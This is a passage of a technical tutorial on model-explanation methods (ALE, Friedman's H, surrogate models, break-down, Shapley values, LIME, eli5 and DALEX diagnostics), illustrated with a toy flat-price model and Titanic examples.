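5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

With the two flats and a cut at size 2, changing the small flat's size from 1 to 2 outside the centre adds 2 to the prediction. Changing the large flat's size from 2 to 3 inside the centre adds 18 − 12 = 6. The running total is 0 at size 1, 2 at size 2 and 8 at size 3. The totals for the two flats are 0 and 8, which average 4. Subtracting 4 gives the finished curve, with values of −4, −2 and 4.

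This calculation doesn't use the predicted price of a small central flat or of a large one outside the centre. It does use predictions for two flats of size 2, which aren't in the data either, but each is one unit from a real flat instead of two. Without the cut at 2, both flats would move all the way from one size to the other, and the calculation would use the small central flat and the large one outside the centre after all. Two rows are too few for the method. With many flats of many sizes, the intervals are narrow and the steps short.

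An ALE curve is harder to read than a partial dependence curve. A partial dependence of 12 at size 3 is the average predicted price if every flat had that size, whereas an ALE value of 4 is only a height above the curve's own average. The ALE curve also joins up different flats, with its left half describing flats outside the centre and its right half describing central ones. Extending the small flat from size 1 to 3 would add 4 to its predicted price, but the curve rises by 8 over that range.

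Apley tested ALE on 200 points scattered closely around a diagonal, with an outcome of x1 + x2² and no noise. For a regression tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves came close to the true line and parabola. Partial dependence was far too high at small values of x1 because it averaged in predictions from a corner with no data, where the tree had overestimated. When Apley added noise and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets, many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE curves were close to the truth every time.

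The correlation in these examples is very strong by design. Real data often cause less trouble. In the Warsaw random forest, surface area and number of rooms are correlated, but *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* finds that their partial dependence and ALE curves run parallel. Molnar reports that the two kinds of curve have usually looked alike in his work too, and suggests using partial dependence when they agree because it is easier to interpret. This is a sensible default, since drawing both to check takes one more line of code.

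When partial dependence and ALE curves disagree, it isn't always clear which to believe. Suppose the model is (x1 + 1) · x2, and in the data x1 and x2 are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Partial dependence on x1 is flat at zero because the positive and negative values of x2 cancel, while the ALE curve is U-shaped. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* calls the flat line misleading. Apley discusses a very similar model and is more cautious, saying that when variables are dependent and interact strongly, it is unclear whether any single-variable curve means much, and the analyst should look at the pair together.

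ALE ignores regions without data, which can also be a drawback. Molnar builds a model that adds two variables, except in one corner without data, where it always predicts 2. Partial dependence jumps because of that corner, while ALE shows two straight lines. The straight lines are the better summary unless the model might be used on cases in that corner, in which case Molnar recommends simulating the data it is likely to receive and computing ALE on that.

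ALE also needs a variable's values to be in order, because it adds up differences in prediction from one value to the next. Categories such as districts have no natural order, so software typically places similar categories side by side, judging similarity by the other variables. A different order can give a different chart. The differences can also be used to rank variables, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) extends them to importance scores for correlated variables.

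### Measuring interactions with Friedman's H

Fanned-out profiles reveal that a variable interacts with something. Friedman and Popescu introduced a statistic for the strength of an interaction in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). If two variables don't interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate curves. H² is the share of the joint effect's variance that this sum misses:

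H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [ PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

Each PD is taken at row i's own values, after subtracting its mean over the data. For the four flats:

| Flat (s, c) | Joint effect | Size alone | Location alone | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −6 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | −4 | 4 | −2 |
| (3, 0) | −2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| (3, 1) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 144 | | | 16 |

So H² = 16/144 = 1/9 and H = 1/3. About 11% of the variance in the joint effect comes from the interaction. A second version of H compares the full prediction with the effect of one variable plus the joint effect of all the others, to check whether that variable interacts with any of them.

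H can be large without a strong interaction, often because weak main effects shrink the denominator. The rival formula g = 4 + 4sc contains the same interaction as f, but size has a smaller effect on its own. For g, H² is 16/96, so H is 0.41. Two variables that barely affect the predictions can have an H near 1. To fix this, Friedman and Popescu divide by the variance of the whole model's predictions, so that only interactions that matter overall score high.

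Correlation can also make H positive when the real process has no interaction, because a flexible model can represent the curved effect of one variable as an interaction between that variable and a near-copy of it. Conversely, H can be 0 even though the formula contains an interaction such as 4sc. With only the flats (1, 0) and (3, 1), the joint effects are −8 and 8, and the separate curves add up to exactly those values, so H is 0.

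Noise also increases H. Computing H takes up to 2n² predictions for a pair of variables and 3n² for one variable against all the others, according to *Feature Interaction*, another chapter of Molnar's book. For 1,000 rows, that is two million and three million predictions. Packages therefore work on samples, and small samples make H unstable.

To judge whether an H is larger than chance would produce, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, generate artificial outcomes from it, retrain the full model on them and recompute H, repeating this several times. They tested the procedure on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 variables, of which eight mattered. After they subtracted the average chance value, the H values showed interactions among the three variables that interact jointly and between the separate interacting pair, with no sign of interaction for the other variables they checked.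 Like learner importance, the procedure requires retraining, so the general R toolkits cannot perform it.

The R package *hstats* specialises in these statistics and covers single variables, pairs and triples. It reports H², so the value for the flats is 0.11:

```r
h <- hstats::hstats(f, X = flats[, c("s", "c")],
                    pred_fun = function(m, X) m(X))
hstats::h2_pairwise(h)
```

### Global surrogate models

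A global surrogate is a simple model, usually a short decision tree, that an analyst trains to imitate a complicated one. It uses the original variables to predict the complicated model's output instead of the observed outcome. iml fits such a tree with `TreeSurrogate$new()` and flashlight with `light_global_surrogate()`.

A surrogate is only worth reading if it imitates well. The usual measure of fidelity is an R² calculated against the model's predictions:

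R² = 1 − Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − t(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where t is the tree and f̄ is the mean prediction. For the four flats, a tree with one split, on either variable, predicts 4 for one side and 12 for the other and reaches only 1 − 80/144 = 0.44. If it splits on location and then splits the central flats by size, it reaches 1 − 8/144 = 0.94. Four leaves reproduce the formula exactly. A tree usually needs many leaves to follow a smooth effect, so the analyst has to trade fidelity against length. Even a fidelity of 1 says nothing about accuracy, since the tree would copy the model's errors too.

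The R package *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) instead approximates the model with an additive surrogate, made up of a constant, one curve per variable and, optionally, one surface per pair of variables. It chooses these terms to minimise the squared distance from the model's predictions, then reports the uninterpreted variation ratio, which is one minus the R² above. For the flats, the best sum of separate effects gives 0, 8, 8 and 16, while the model predicts 2, 6, 6 and 18. The ratio is 16/144, the same as H² here because there are only two variables and every combination occurs once. The surrogate's fidelity is therefore 0.89, twice that of the one-split tree, and adding the surface for the pair makes it exact.

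On a standard simulated problem with ten variables, the team approximated a neural network using ten single-variable curves and 45 pairwise terms. The ratio was 0.0012 on the training rows and 0.0053 on new ones, so the surrogate missed about half a percent of the variation in new data. The team also repeated Apley's simulation with correlated variables, and their curves stayed close to the ALE curves and the true effects. But 55 terms are a lot to read, and a surrogate limited to pairs can't represent an interaction among three variables, although the ratio will be high when that matters.

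### The functions compared

The three R toolkits draw the same curves with quite different defaults:

| | DALEX `model_profile()` | flashlight `light_profile()` | iml `FeatureEffect$new()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default curve | Partial dependence | Partial dependence | ALE |
| Other curves | Local dependence, ALE | ALE; average outcome, prediction or residual | Partial dependence, individual profiles |
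| Grid | Up to 101 points | About 11 points | 20 points |
| Rows | Random sample of 100 | Up to 1,000 | All |
| Centring | ALE around the mean prediction | Optional for partial dependence | Optional, at a chosen value |
| Groups | `groups`, or `k` for clusters | `by` | None |
| Two-way plots | None | `light_profile2d()` | Pass two variables |
| H statistic | None | `light_interaction()` | `Interaction$new()` |

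These calls ask each package for an ALE curve of age, using the Titanic objects from earlier:

```r
DALEX::model_profile(in_dalex, variables = "age",
                     type = "accumulated", N = NULL)
flashlight::light_profile(in_flashlight, v = "age", type = "ale")
iml::FeatureEffect$new(in_iml, feature = "age", method = "ale")
```

DALEX samples 100 rows by default, so few that the curve changes visibly between runs. Setting `N = NULL` uses every row. Plotting with `geom = "profiles"` draws the individual profiles behind the average. In iml, `method = "pdp+ice"` does the same, and `FeatureEffects$new()` computes the effects of all the variables at once. flashlight has a separate function for individual profiles, `light_ice()`.

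flashlight's `light_effects()` puts partial dependence, the average prediction and the average observed outcome on one chart, and `plot(use = "all")` adds ALE. A gap between the average prediction and the average outcome points to a poor fit. A gap between the average prediction and partial dependence usually means that correlated variables share the effect. flashlight also applies case weights. If the large central flat stands for five flats, partial dependence on size goes from 5 to 15 instead of from 4 to 12.

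Two-way plots from different packages can show different quantities. A two-way partial dependence plot shows the total effect of both variables, which for the flats is 2, 6, 6 and 18. A two-way ALE plot shows only what remains after removing their separate effects, which is 2, −2, −2 and 2. If the variables don't interact, the partial dependence plot shows a sloping surface and the ALE plot is zero everywhere.

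Training data do less harm here than in importance scores, as mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* confirms, and Apley intended ALE for the training data.

In Python, dalex's `model_profile()` draws the same three types of curve. scikit-learn's `PartialDependenceDisplay.from_estimator()` draws partial dependence, individual profiles or both, with optional centring, and a contour plot for a pair of variables. It doesn't draw ALE curves. By default, its grid runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out the sparse ends where curves are least reliable. eli5 has no effect plots, so for a whole model it shows the direction of an effect only through linear model coefficients.

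### Effects in the model and effects in the world

All these curves show how the model's predictions change, which may differ from how the real outcome would change. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* uses the example of a model of lung-cancer survival. A profile shows how the prediction changes with the treatment, but a causal model is needed to estimate how a patient's survival would change. Suppose doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, and the data don't record how sick they were. An accurate model will then predict shorter survival with stronger treatment, and its profile will slope downwards, even though weakening the treatment would not help anyone live longer.

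A partial dependence curve estimates a causal effect under three strong conditions. The model must be accurate, including for the altered rows. The other variables must include everything that influences both the variable of interest and the outcome. None of these other variables may be a consequence of the variable of interest. The Warsaw flats could easily violate the last condition, because an extension often adds a room. The curve for surface area holds the number of rooms fixed, so it leaves out the extra room's effect on the price.

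## Explaining a single prediction

An individual profile shows what the model would predict if the flat were a different size. An owner may instead ask why its predicted price is so high. The large central flat, (3, 1), has a predicted price of 18, compared with an average of 8 for all four flats. Break-down and Shapley values are two ways to divide that difference of 10 between size and location.

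### Break-down

A break-down starts from the average prediction and fixes the flat's variables one at a time:

1. Run the model on every row of the data and average the predictions.
2. Write the flat's value of one variable into every row, run the model again and take the new average. The change in the average is that variable's contribution.
3. Keep that value in place and do the same with the next variable, until every row is a copy of the flat.

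| Step | Predictions for the four rows | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 6, 6, 18 | 8 | |
| Set size to 3 | 6, 18, 6, 18 | 12 | Size: 4 |
| Set location to 1 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 | Location: 6 |

The contributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. But if location comes first, the average again goes from 8 to 12 to 18, and location gets 4 and size gets 6. The order matters because the formula contains the product 4sc, and the variable that comes last is assigned more of its effect. Without interactions, the order makes no difference. In a linear model, for example, variable j always contributes βⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ), its coefficient times the distance from the variable's mean.

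The order in which variables are fixed can even change a contribution's sign. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a draft chapter of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, gives an example using only the Titanic's survival records. Of all the males aboard, 20.5% survived, compared with 11 of the 12 boys in second class (91.7%). The difference can be split between class and age in two ways, both arithmetically correct. Fixing class first lowers the rate to 13.5%, so second class contributes −7.0 points and being a boy contributes 78.2. Fixing age first raises the rate to 40.7%, so being a boy contributes 20.2 points and second class contributes 51.0.

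DALEX deals with this by ordering the variables by how far each one moves the average prediction when fixed alone, with the largest effects first. For the flat, size and location tie at 4, so which comes first is arbitrary. The analyst can set the `order` argument instead, which helps when comparing several people, because the default order may differ between them.

Another option in DALEX, `type = "break_down_interactions"`, shows some pairs of variables as one bar. It calculates each pair's interaction by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect, which gives 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 for the flat. It then ranks pairs and single variables together by absolute size, and shows a pair as one bar if the pair ranks above both of its variables. The flat's interaction ranks below both variables, so the output keeps them separate. A larger `interaction_preference` makes pairs appear more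 often.

The chapter applies this to Johnny D, an 8-year-old boy in first class with a fare of 72. A random forest gives him a 0.422 chance of survival, compared with an average of 0.235. Fixing his class alone raises the average prediction by 0.185 and fixing his fare alone raises it by 0.143, but fixing both raises it by only 0.098. His fare is high for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class. Together, the two values describe a cheap first-class ticket, so it makes sense to show them as a single bar. The method ranks pairs without a significance test, though, so some of them may be noise in a small dataset.

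### Shapley values

The Shapley value of a variable is its average contribution over all possible orders. For the flat, that is (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 for size and 5 for location. In general, with p variables,

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that leaves out j

where v(S) is the average prediction after fixing the variables in S at the observation's own values. The weights are the same as in SAGE, which divides up a model's accuracy instead of one prediction. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to predictive models in 2010, and it became popular after Lundberg and Lee published their SHAP method and its Python package in 2017.

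Another draft chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, lists four attractive properties of Shapley values. Contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Interchangeable variables get equal values. A variable that never changes the prediction gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. For example, f is the sum of 2s and 4sc. For the flat (3, 1), 2s gives size 2 and location 0, while 4sc gives size 3 and location 5, so each variable again gets 5 in total. For the same reason, a random forest's Shapley values are the averages of its trees' Shapley values.

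Averaging removes the arbitrary order but also hides the interaction. The same chapter shows this for Henry, the 47-year-old first-class passenger whose individual profile for class came up earlier. DALEX calculated his contributions for 25 random orders:

| Variable | Shapley value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.159 | 0.121 | 0.232 |
| Male | −0.127 | −0.157 | −0.101 |
| Aged 47 | −0.060 | −0.149 | −0.005 |
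| Embarked at Cherbourg | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.118 |
| No siblings or spouse aboard | −0.009 | −0.036 | 0.008 |
| No parents or children aboard | −0.005 | −0.028 | 0.003 |
| Fare of 25 | 0.002 | −0.032 | 0.070 |

Henry's predicted chance, 0.246, is close to the average only because the contributions of his class and his sex nearly cancel out. Both contributions vary with the order of the variables, but neither changes sign. The forest does use the fare, although the fare's value is only 0.002. Its contribution ranges from −0.032 to 0.070, depending on which variables come before it, and in the version with interactions, fare and port of embarkation form a pair that contributes 0.107. DALEX draws the spread as boxplots by default, and they are worth keeping because a wide box that crosses zero is a good reason to run the version with interactions.

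In a logistic regression, the order in which variables are added changes their contributions to the probability but not to the log-odds. Suppose the reference person has log-odds of 0 and two variables each add 2. The probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98, so whichever variable comes first gets 0.38 and the other gets 0.10.

### Approximating Shapley values

The seven Titanic variables can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Because v(S) depends only on which variables are fixed, there are only 128 different averages to calculate. That number doubles with each extra variable, so packages take shortcuts.

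**Sampled orders.** DALEX's `type = "shap"` runs the break-down for 25 random orders and averages the results. For the flat, each order attributes either 4 or 6 to size, so the average of 25 is typically off by about 0.2. flashlight has offered the same method since version 0.5.0, through `light_breakdown()` with `visit_strategy = "permutation"`. Its default strategy is a single break-down that starts with the most important variables. Increasing the number of orders, set by `B` in DALEX and `n_perm` in flashlight, reduces the error.

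iml's `Shapley$new()` also draws a random order each time, but it starts from one random row instead of the whole dataset. If it draws the small flat outside the centre and changes size first, the prediction goes from 2 to 6 to 18, so size gets 4 and location gets 12. If it draws the small central flat, size gets 12 and location gets 0. Size's contribution averages 5 over all rows and orders, but single draws range from 0 to 12. With the default of 100 draws, the typical error is about 0.56. The contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the sampled rows, which may differ a little from the average for the whole dataset. On a large dataset, iml makes far fewer predictions than a method that uses every row.

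**Kernel SHAP.** This method turns the calculation into a regression. *kernelshap*, the documentation of the R package that implements it, describes the steps:

1. Pick a set of variables and record it as a row of ones (fixed) and zeros (not fixed).
2. Write the observation's values of the fixed variables into every row of the data, and average the predictions.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the unaltered data.
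4. Repeat for many sets, then regress the results on the ones and zeros, forcing the coefficients to add up to the prediction minus the average. The coefficients are the Shapley values.

Each set S gets the weight (p − 1) / [C(p, |S|) · |S| · (p − |S|)], where C(p, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Sets with very few or nearly all of the variables therefore get the most weight. For the flat, fixing either size or location alone gives 4, and the two coefficients must add up to 10, so the closest fit is 5 for each.

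With up to eight variables, *kernelshap* by default evaluates every subset of them, so its results are exact for the chosen data. With more than eight, it evaluates the subsets with the largest weights exactly and samples the rest until the standard errors are small. It also reports those standard errors and whether the sampling converged, which DALEX's and iml's own methods do not.

DALEX 2.5.1 added kernel SHAP to `predict_parts()`, according to its changelog. In the source code (*Instance Level Parts of the Model Predictions*), the function passes the explainer's whole dataset to *kernelshap* by default. The *kernelshap* documentation describes 50 to 500 rows as typical, so it makes sense to limit the rows with `N`. The function can also combine the attributions for a group of observations into one explanation. The help text calls this type `aggregated_shap`, but the code accepts only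 `shap_aggregated`.

flashlight has gone the other way. Since 2020, its `add_shap()` function could store approximate SHAP values in the flashlight object for use in importance scores and scatter plots. Version 1.0.0 of flashlight, released on 13 October 2025, deprecated that function and every `type = "shap"` option. It points users to kernelshap, which Mayer also co-wrote, or to fastshap, another R package for Shapley values. `light_breakdown()` remains.

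With the Titanic objects from earlier, the calls are:

```r
person <- x_test[1, ]

DALEX::predict_parts(in_dalex, person, type = "shap", B = 100)
flashlight::light_breakdown(in_flashlight, new_obs = test[1, ],
                            visit_strategy = "permutation", n_perm = 100)
iml::Shapley$new(in_iml, x.interest = person, sample.size = 1000)
kernelshap::kernelshap(forest, X = person, pred_fun = p_survived,
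                       bg_X = x_test[sample(nrow(x_test), 200), ])
```

### What the background data change

All these methods average over a dataset, usually known as the background data, and the contributions explain the difference from that dataset's average. Changing the background changes the answer, even though the model and the flat stay the same:

| Background | Average prediction | Size | Location |
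|---|---|---|---|
| All four flats | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| The two central flats | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| The two large flats | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| The small flat outside the centre | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| All four, with the large central flat counted five times | 13 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each row in the table is correct for its own background. When the background is other central flats, location contributes nothing to the flat's prediction. A bank explaining a refusal might use approved applicants as the background, because the applicant wants to know what distinguished their case from the approved ones. A report should therefore state the background beside the contributions. The last row needs case weights. flashlight applies them, *kernelshap* accepts them as `bg_w`, and DALEX's break-down has no argument for them.

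Correlated variables cause the same problem here as in permutation importance. To explain Johnny D's prediction, the break-down sets age to 8 in every row, including those of the deck crew. The forest's training data contained no eight-year-old deck crew, so part of the contribution attributed to Johnny's age rests on extrapolation.

A conditional version of the Shapley value avoids impossible rows by averaging only over plausible ones, but this changes the meaning of the result. Suppose a city has only two flats, with (size, location) values of (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the model predicts twice the size, ignoring location. For the large flat, overwriting the columns gives contributions of 2 for size and 0 for location. The conditional version gives 1 to each, because in this city a flat's size can be inferred from its location. That result would mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses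 a protected characteristic. DALEX, flashlight, iml and kernelshap all overwrite columns, so their contributions describe what the model uses, but some of the rows they average over are impossible.

### Contributions are not advice

The owner cannot tell from a contribution of 5 for size how a change in size would affect the predicted price. If the large central flat shrank to size 1, its predicted price would fall by 12. The small central flat has a contribution of −5 for size because it is smaller than average, although each extra unit of size would raise its predicted price by 6. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* attributes the problem to the method's origin in game theory, where the aim is to share out a payoff, while an analyst usually wants to know how the players affect it. Individual profiles show directly how the model's prediction would change with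 size.

A variable's contribution also doesn't show that the variable caused the outcome. Boarding at Cherbourg adds 0.051 to Henry's predicted chance of survival, but the port itself is very unlikely to have affected whether he was rescued. It probably stands in for something else, such as wealth.

*Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions* (Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues, 2023) documents a `describe()` function that turns a break-down or a set of Shapley values into a paragraph explaining why the prediction is above or below average. The paragraph is convenient for a report, but readers who see only this text can more easily mistake the reasons it gives for real-world causes.

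### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single observation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in 2016. Molnar's chapter *LIME* gives the definition:

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here G is a family of simple models, such as linear regressions, and L measures how far g is from the black box f, with weights πₓ that favour points near x. Ω penalises complexity. In practice the analyst sets the complexity by choosing how many variables g may use. The steps are:

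1. Generate many variations of the observation.
2. Run the black-box model on each of them.
3. Weight each variation by its closeness to the observation.
4. Fit the simple model to the black box's predictions with these weights, and read its coefficients.

For text, the variations are copies with random words removed. Molnar's chapter explains why a classifier marked the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam with a probability of 0.99. The classifier gave every variation without "channel!" a probability of 0.17, and "channel!" was the only word with a weight above zero. For a harmless comment, every word got a weight of zero, because removing any one of them changed nothing.

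**The width of the neighbourhood.** For tabular data, someone has to choose how wide the neighbourhood is. A linear model fitted to the four flats as variations of (3, 1), all with equal weight, adds 4 to the price per unit of size and 8 for a central location. These are averages over the whole city. Without the flat that differs in both size and location, the fit adds 6 per unit and 12 for the centre, which are the true local effects of the model being explained for the large central flat. Either set of numbers could appear on a chart titled "LIME explanation".

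LIME's original Python package sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar finds no good justification for the 0.75 and considers the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem. In his example, which has one variable with a curved effect, changing only the width reverses the direction of the estimated effect at the same point. He advises trying several widths and checking whether the explanation makes sense. It is safer to report only the conclusions that hold for every reasonable width.

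Sampling adds more uncertainty. For tables, LIME's Python package draws each variable from its own normal distribution, which ignores correlations and so creates unlikely rows. It also centres the samples on the training data, not the observation. Repeating the sampling can change the explanation, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in a simulation that two nearly identical points could get very different explanations. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a data scientist can manipulate LIME to hide a model's bias, which matters when the person who built the model also supplies the explanation.

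**iml.** `LocalModel$new()` avoids some of these problems. It uses real rows from the data rather than artificial ones and weights them by Gower proximity, which needs no kernel width. The Gower distance between two rows is an average over the variables, where a numeric variable contributes the difference divided by its range, and a categorical variable contributes 0 if the rows match and 1 if they don't. Proximity is one minus that distance. For the flat (3, 1), the two flats that differ in one variable have a weight of 0.5, and the one that differs in both has a weight of 0. The width of the neighbourhood is still partly a choice, because `gower.power` narrows it by raising the proximities to a power.

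iml plots effects, which are coefficients multiplied by the observation's values. This can mislead. For one census tract in the Boston housing data, with an average of 6.575 rooms per home, a local model has a coefficient of 2.93 for rooms, so the chart shows an effect of 19.3. A tract with the average number of rooms, about 6.28, would have an effect of 18.4 under the same coefficient. Less than 1 of the 19.3 reflects anything unusual about this tract.

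The analyst can check the fit by calling the `LocalModel` object's `predict()` method on the observation and some similar rows, then comparing the simple model's predictions with the black box's. If they match poorly, the coefficients describe a different function. A good match is necessary but isn't enough to make the coefficients trustworthy. The simple model fits the flat's narrow neighbourhood perfectly, but a plane can pass through any three points.

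**eli5.** For text, `TextExplainer` generates 5,000 variations of a document by default and fits a simple classifier to them. It suits pipelines that eli5 can't open directly:

```python
import eli5.lime

lime_text = eli5.lime.TextExplainer(n_samples=5000, random_state=1)
lime_text.fit(message, pipeline.predict_proba)
lime_text.show_prediction(target_names=group_names)
lime_text.metrics_
```

In ELI5's tutorial, a black-box pipeline assigns a message about kidney stones to the medicine group with a probability of 0.995, and the display highlights the words that matter. The last line of the code checks how closely the simple classifier matches the pipeline on generated texts that `TextExplainer` held back. The classifier's score is 0.987, so it nearly always assigns the same label as the pipeline. The mean KL divergence, which measures the gap between the two models' probabilities, is 0.020,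 where 0 is a perfect match. If these numbers are poor, the highlighted words don't reliably explain the pipeline's prediction. The options `char_based` and `position_dependent` can improve the fit by letting the simple classifier use characters or word positions. According to ELI5's documentation, this may require more samples.

DALEXtra's `predict_surrogate()` lets DALEX users run several versions of LIME. One is localModel, described in ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package*. localModel first converts each variable to a yes/no question, such as whether its value falls in the same group as the observation's. The results are easy to read, but they depend on how the package forms the groups.

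### eli5's explanations from inside the model

For models that eli5 can open, `show_prediction()` reads the contributions from the model itself. There is no sampling, so repeated runs agree exactly.

For a linear model, eli5 calculates each contribution as the coefficient times the variable's value and puts the intercept in a `<BIAS>` row. The best additive approximation to the flats' formula is −4 + 4s + 8c. For the flat (3, 1), this gives −4 for the bias, 12 for size and 8 for location, which add up to 16. Break-down instead measures from the average flat, so it adds 4 for size and 4 for location to an average of 8.

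The difference arises because coefficient times value compares the observation with one whose variables are all zero, and no flat has size 0. If construction year were a variable, its contribution would be the coefficient times about 2,000, and the bias would be a large number of the opposite sign. The method works well for word counts, eli5's original use, because zero means that the word is absent. For other variables, analysts can fix the problem by subtracting the mean before training.

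**Trees.** Since version 0.3, eli5 has explained predictions of decision trees, random forests and boosted trees by following the observation's path from the root to a leaf. Each split changes the average outcome, and eli5 attributes that change to the variable used for the split. Suppose a tree reproduces the flats' formula and splits on location first. The average is 8 at the root, 12 among the central flats and 18 at the leaf for (3, 1), so location contributes 4 and size contributes 6.

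This is a break-down whose order is set by the tree's splits, and it has a consistent bias. Trees split first on the variable that reduces the error most, and an interaction gives extra credit to the variable that splits last. In this example, location is the more important variable overall, with a permutation importance of 80 against 64, but it gets the smaller contribution. Exact Shapley values would be 5 for each variable. Averaging over a forest reduces the bias, since different trees use different orders, but strong variables still tend to split early. For tree models, eli5's contributions are therefore useful for identifying which variables took part in a prediction, but less reliable for ranking them.

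For Keras image classifiers, eli5 uses Grad-CAM to draw a heat map of the regions that favoured a class. The latest release works with current Keras models. ELI5's changelog lists support for Keras 3 and TensorFlow 2 in version 0.16.0, although its *Overview* page still limits the feature to TensorFlow 1.x.

### Token probabilities for language models

Version 0.15.0 of eli5, released on 6 April 2025, added a display for text generated by language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and OpenAI's interface can return the probability of each token. The analyst requests the probabilities with `logprobs=True` and passes the response to `eli5.explain_prediction()`. eli5 then colours likely tokens green and unlikely ones red, in proportion to the log probability.

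The token probability display can show where the model had close alternatives. ELI5's *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions* applies it to a task that extracts a product's properties from a description. If a token in a price or a size were red, a developer would know to check that field by hand.

The function does not explain why the model produced the token. It returns no contributions for the words of the prompt, so the developer can't see which part of the description led to the price. This makes it different from everything else in this section, including eli5's own highlighting of text, which uses similar colours. A low probability may also reflect wording instead of doubt: if "cheap" and "inexpensive" each have a probability of 0.5, either will look uncertain even though the meaning is clear. A high probability does not mean that an answer is right.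 According to eli5's documentation, the probabilities can also mislead when a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, comes before the answer. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches it, so the final tokens look nearly certain even if the reasoning was weak.

### When to distrust a prediction

Contributions describe how the model arrived at a prediction, whether the prediction is good or bad. DALEX's `predict_diagnostics()` checks how the model performs on similar cases. It finds the observation's nearest neighbours by Gower distance and compares their residuals with those of all the other rows:

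```r
near <- DALEX::predict_diagnostics(in_dalex, person, neighbors = 50)
plot(near)
mean(in_dalex$residuals[near$neighbors_id])

DALEX::predict_diagnostics(in_dalex, person, neighbors = 10,
                           variables = "age")
```

DALEX's `predict_diagnostics()` uses 50 neighbours by default (source code, *Instance Level Residual Diagnostics*), but about 20 often work well, according to *Local-diagnostics Plots*. That chapter's example code sets the number with the argument `neighbours`. Since version 2.1.1, DALEX has spelled it `neighbors` and silently ignored the British spelling, so anyone who copies the example gets the default of 50. An observation in the explainer's data also counts as one of its own neighbours.

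The clearest warning is when the neighbours' residuals centre away from zero. The residuals of the 25 similar Warsaw flats mentioned earlier centred on about 500 euros per square metre, so the forest's prediction for another flat of that kind is probably about 500 euros per square metre too low. When the residuals centre on zero but spread widely, as in Ronaldo's case, the model may be right on average for similar people, but its prediction for this person could be far off.

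The function also prints a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two distributions of residuals. For Henry, the chapter reports a gap of 0.48 and a p-value of about 4 in 10 billion. With a yes/no outcome, however, the test can give a small p-value even when the model's predicted probabilities are correct. Suppose the neighbours have a true survival probability of 0.3, everyone else has 0.1, and the model predicts both probabilities correctly. The neighbours' residuals are 0.7 or −0.3 and the others' are 0.9 or −0.1, so the gap is 0.7.

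The mean residual of the neighbours, calculated in the third line of the code, is more informative. With 50 neighbours and predictions near 0.25, chance can move it by about 0.12 in either direction. The signs of individual residuals are a poor guide because every victim has a negative residual, even under a perfect model. With 10 neighbours, most of the residuals near Henry are negative, which the chapter reads as a possible sign that the predictions there are too high, but most people in such a group died. The chapter's plot for the larger neighbourhood shows residuals shifted slightly towards positive values.

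If you name a variable in `variables`, the function instead draws the neighbours' individual profiles for it, along with their residuals. If the profiles lie close together, small differences between people barely affect the prediction. The age profiles are fairly close together for Henry's neighbours but far apart for Johnny D's, so the forest might have given a quite different answer for a boy only slightly different from Johnny D. Profiles that are close but not parallel, like those for class among Henry's neighbours, show an interaction and are no cause for distrust.

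Both checks depend on the neighbours being similar to the observation, but the function always returns the number requested, however distant they are. An unusual observation may have no close neighbours, in which case the model is extrapolating and the neighbours' residuals are weak evidence about the prediction. Comparing the distances from `gower::gower_dist()` with those between typical rows shows whether this has happened. Gower distance also treats every variable as equally important, so two people can count as close even though they differ on the variable that most affects the predictions. As with any check on residuals, the explainer needs to contain held-out data.

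## Comparing several models and reporting the results

Each explanation so far describes a single model. Explanations of two equally accurate models may differ even when the data are the same, so analysts often explain several models and compare the results.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

Breiman (2001), who named the Rashomon effect, used linear regression to explain it. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30. Analysts usually keep the model with the lowest error, but many others typically come within 1% of it. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and the only overlap is one variable shared by the first and third. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three variables, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 different solutions with about the same test error.

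Correlated variables make such ties more likely. In the simulation from the first section, where the outcome follows sin((3x1 + x2)/5) plus noise, Biecek and colleagues trace each model's explanation to how it learns. The decision tree uses the best variable at every split, and x1 is always a better choice than the correlated x2, up to the tree's limit of three levels. The random forest uses x3 instead at the splits where x1 isn't a candidate.

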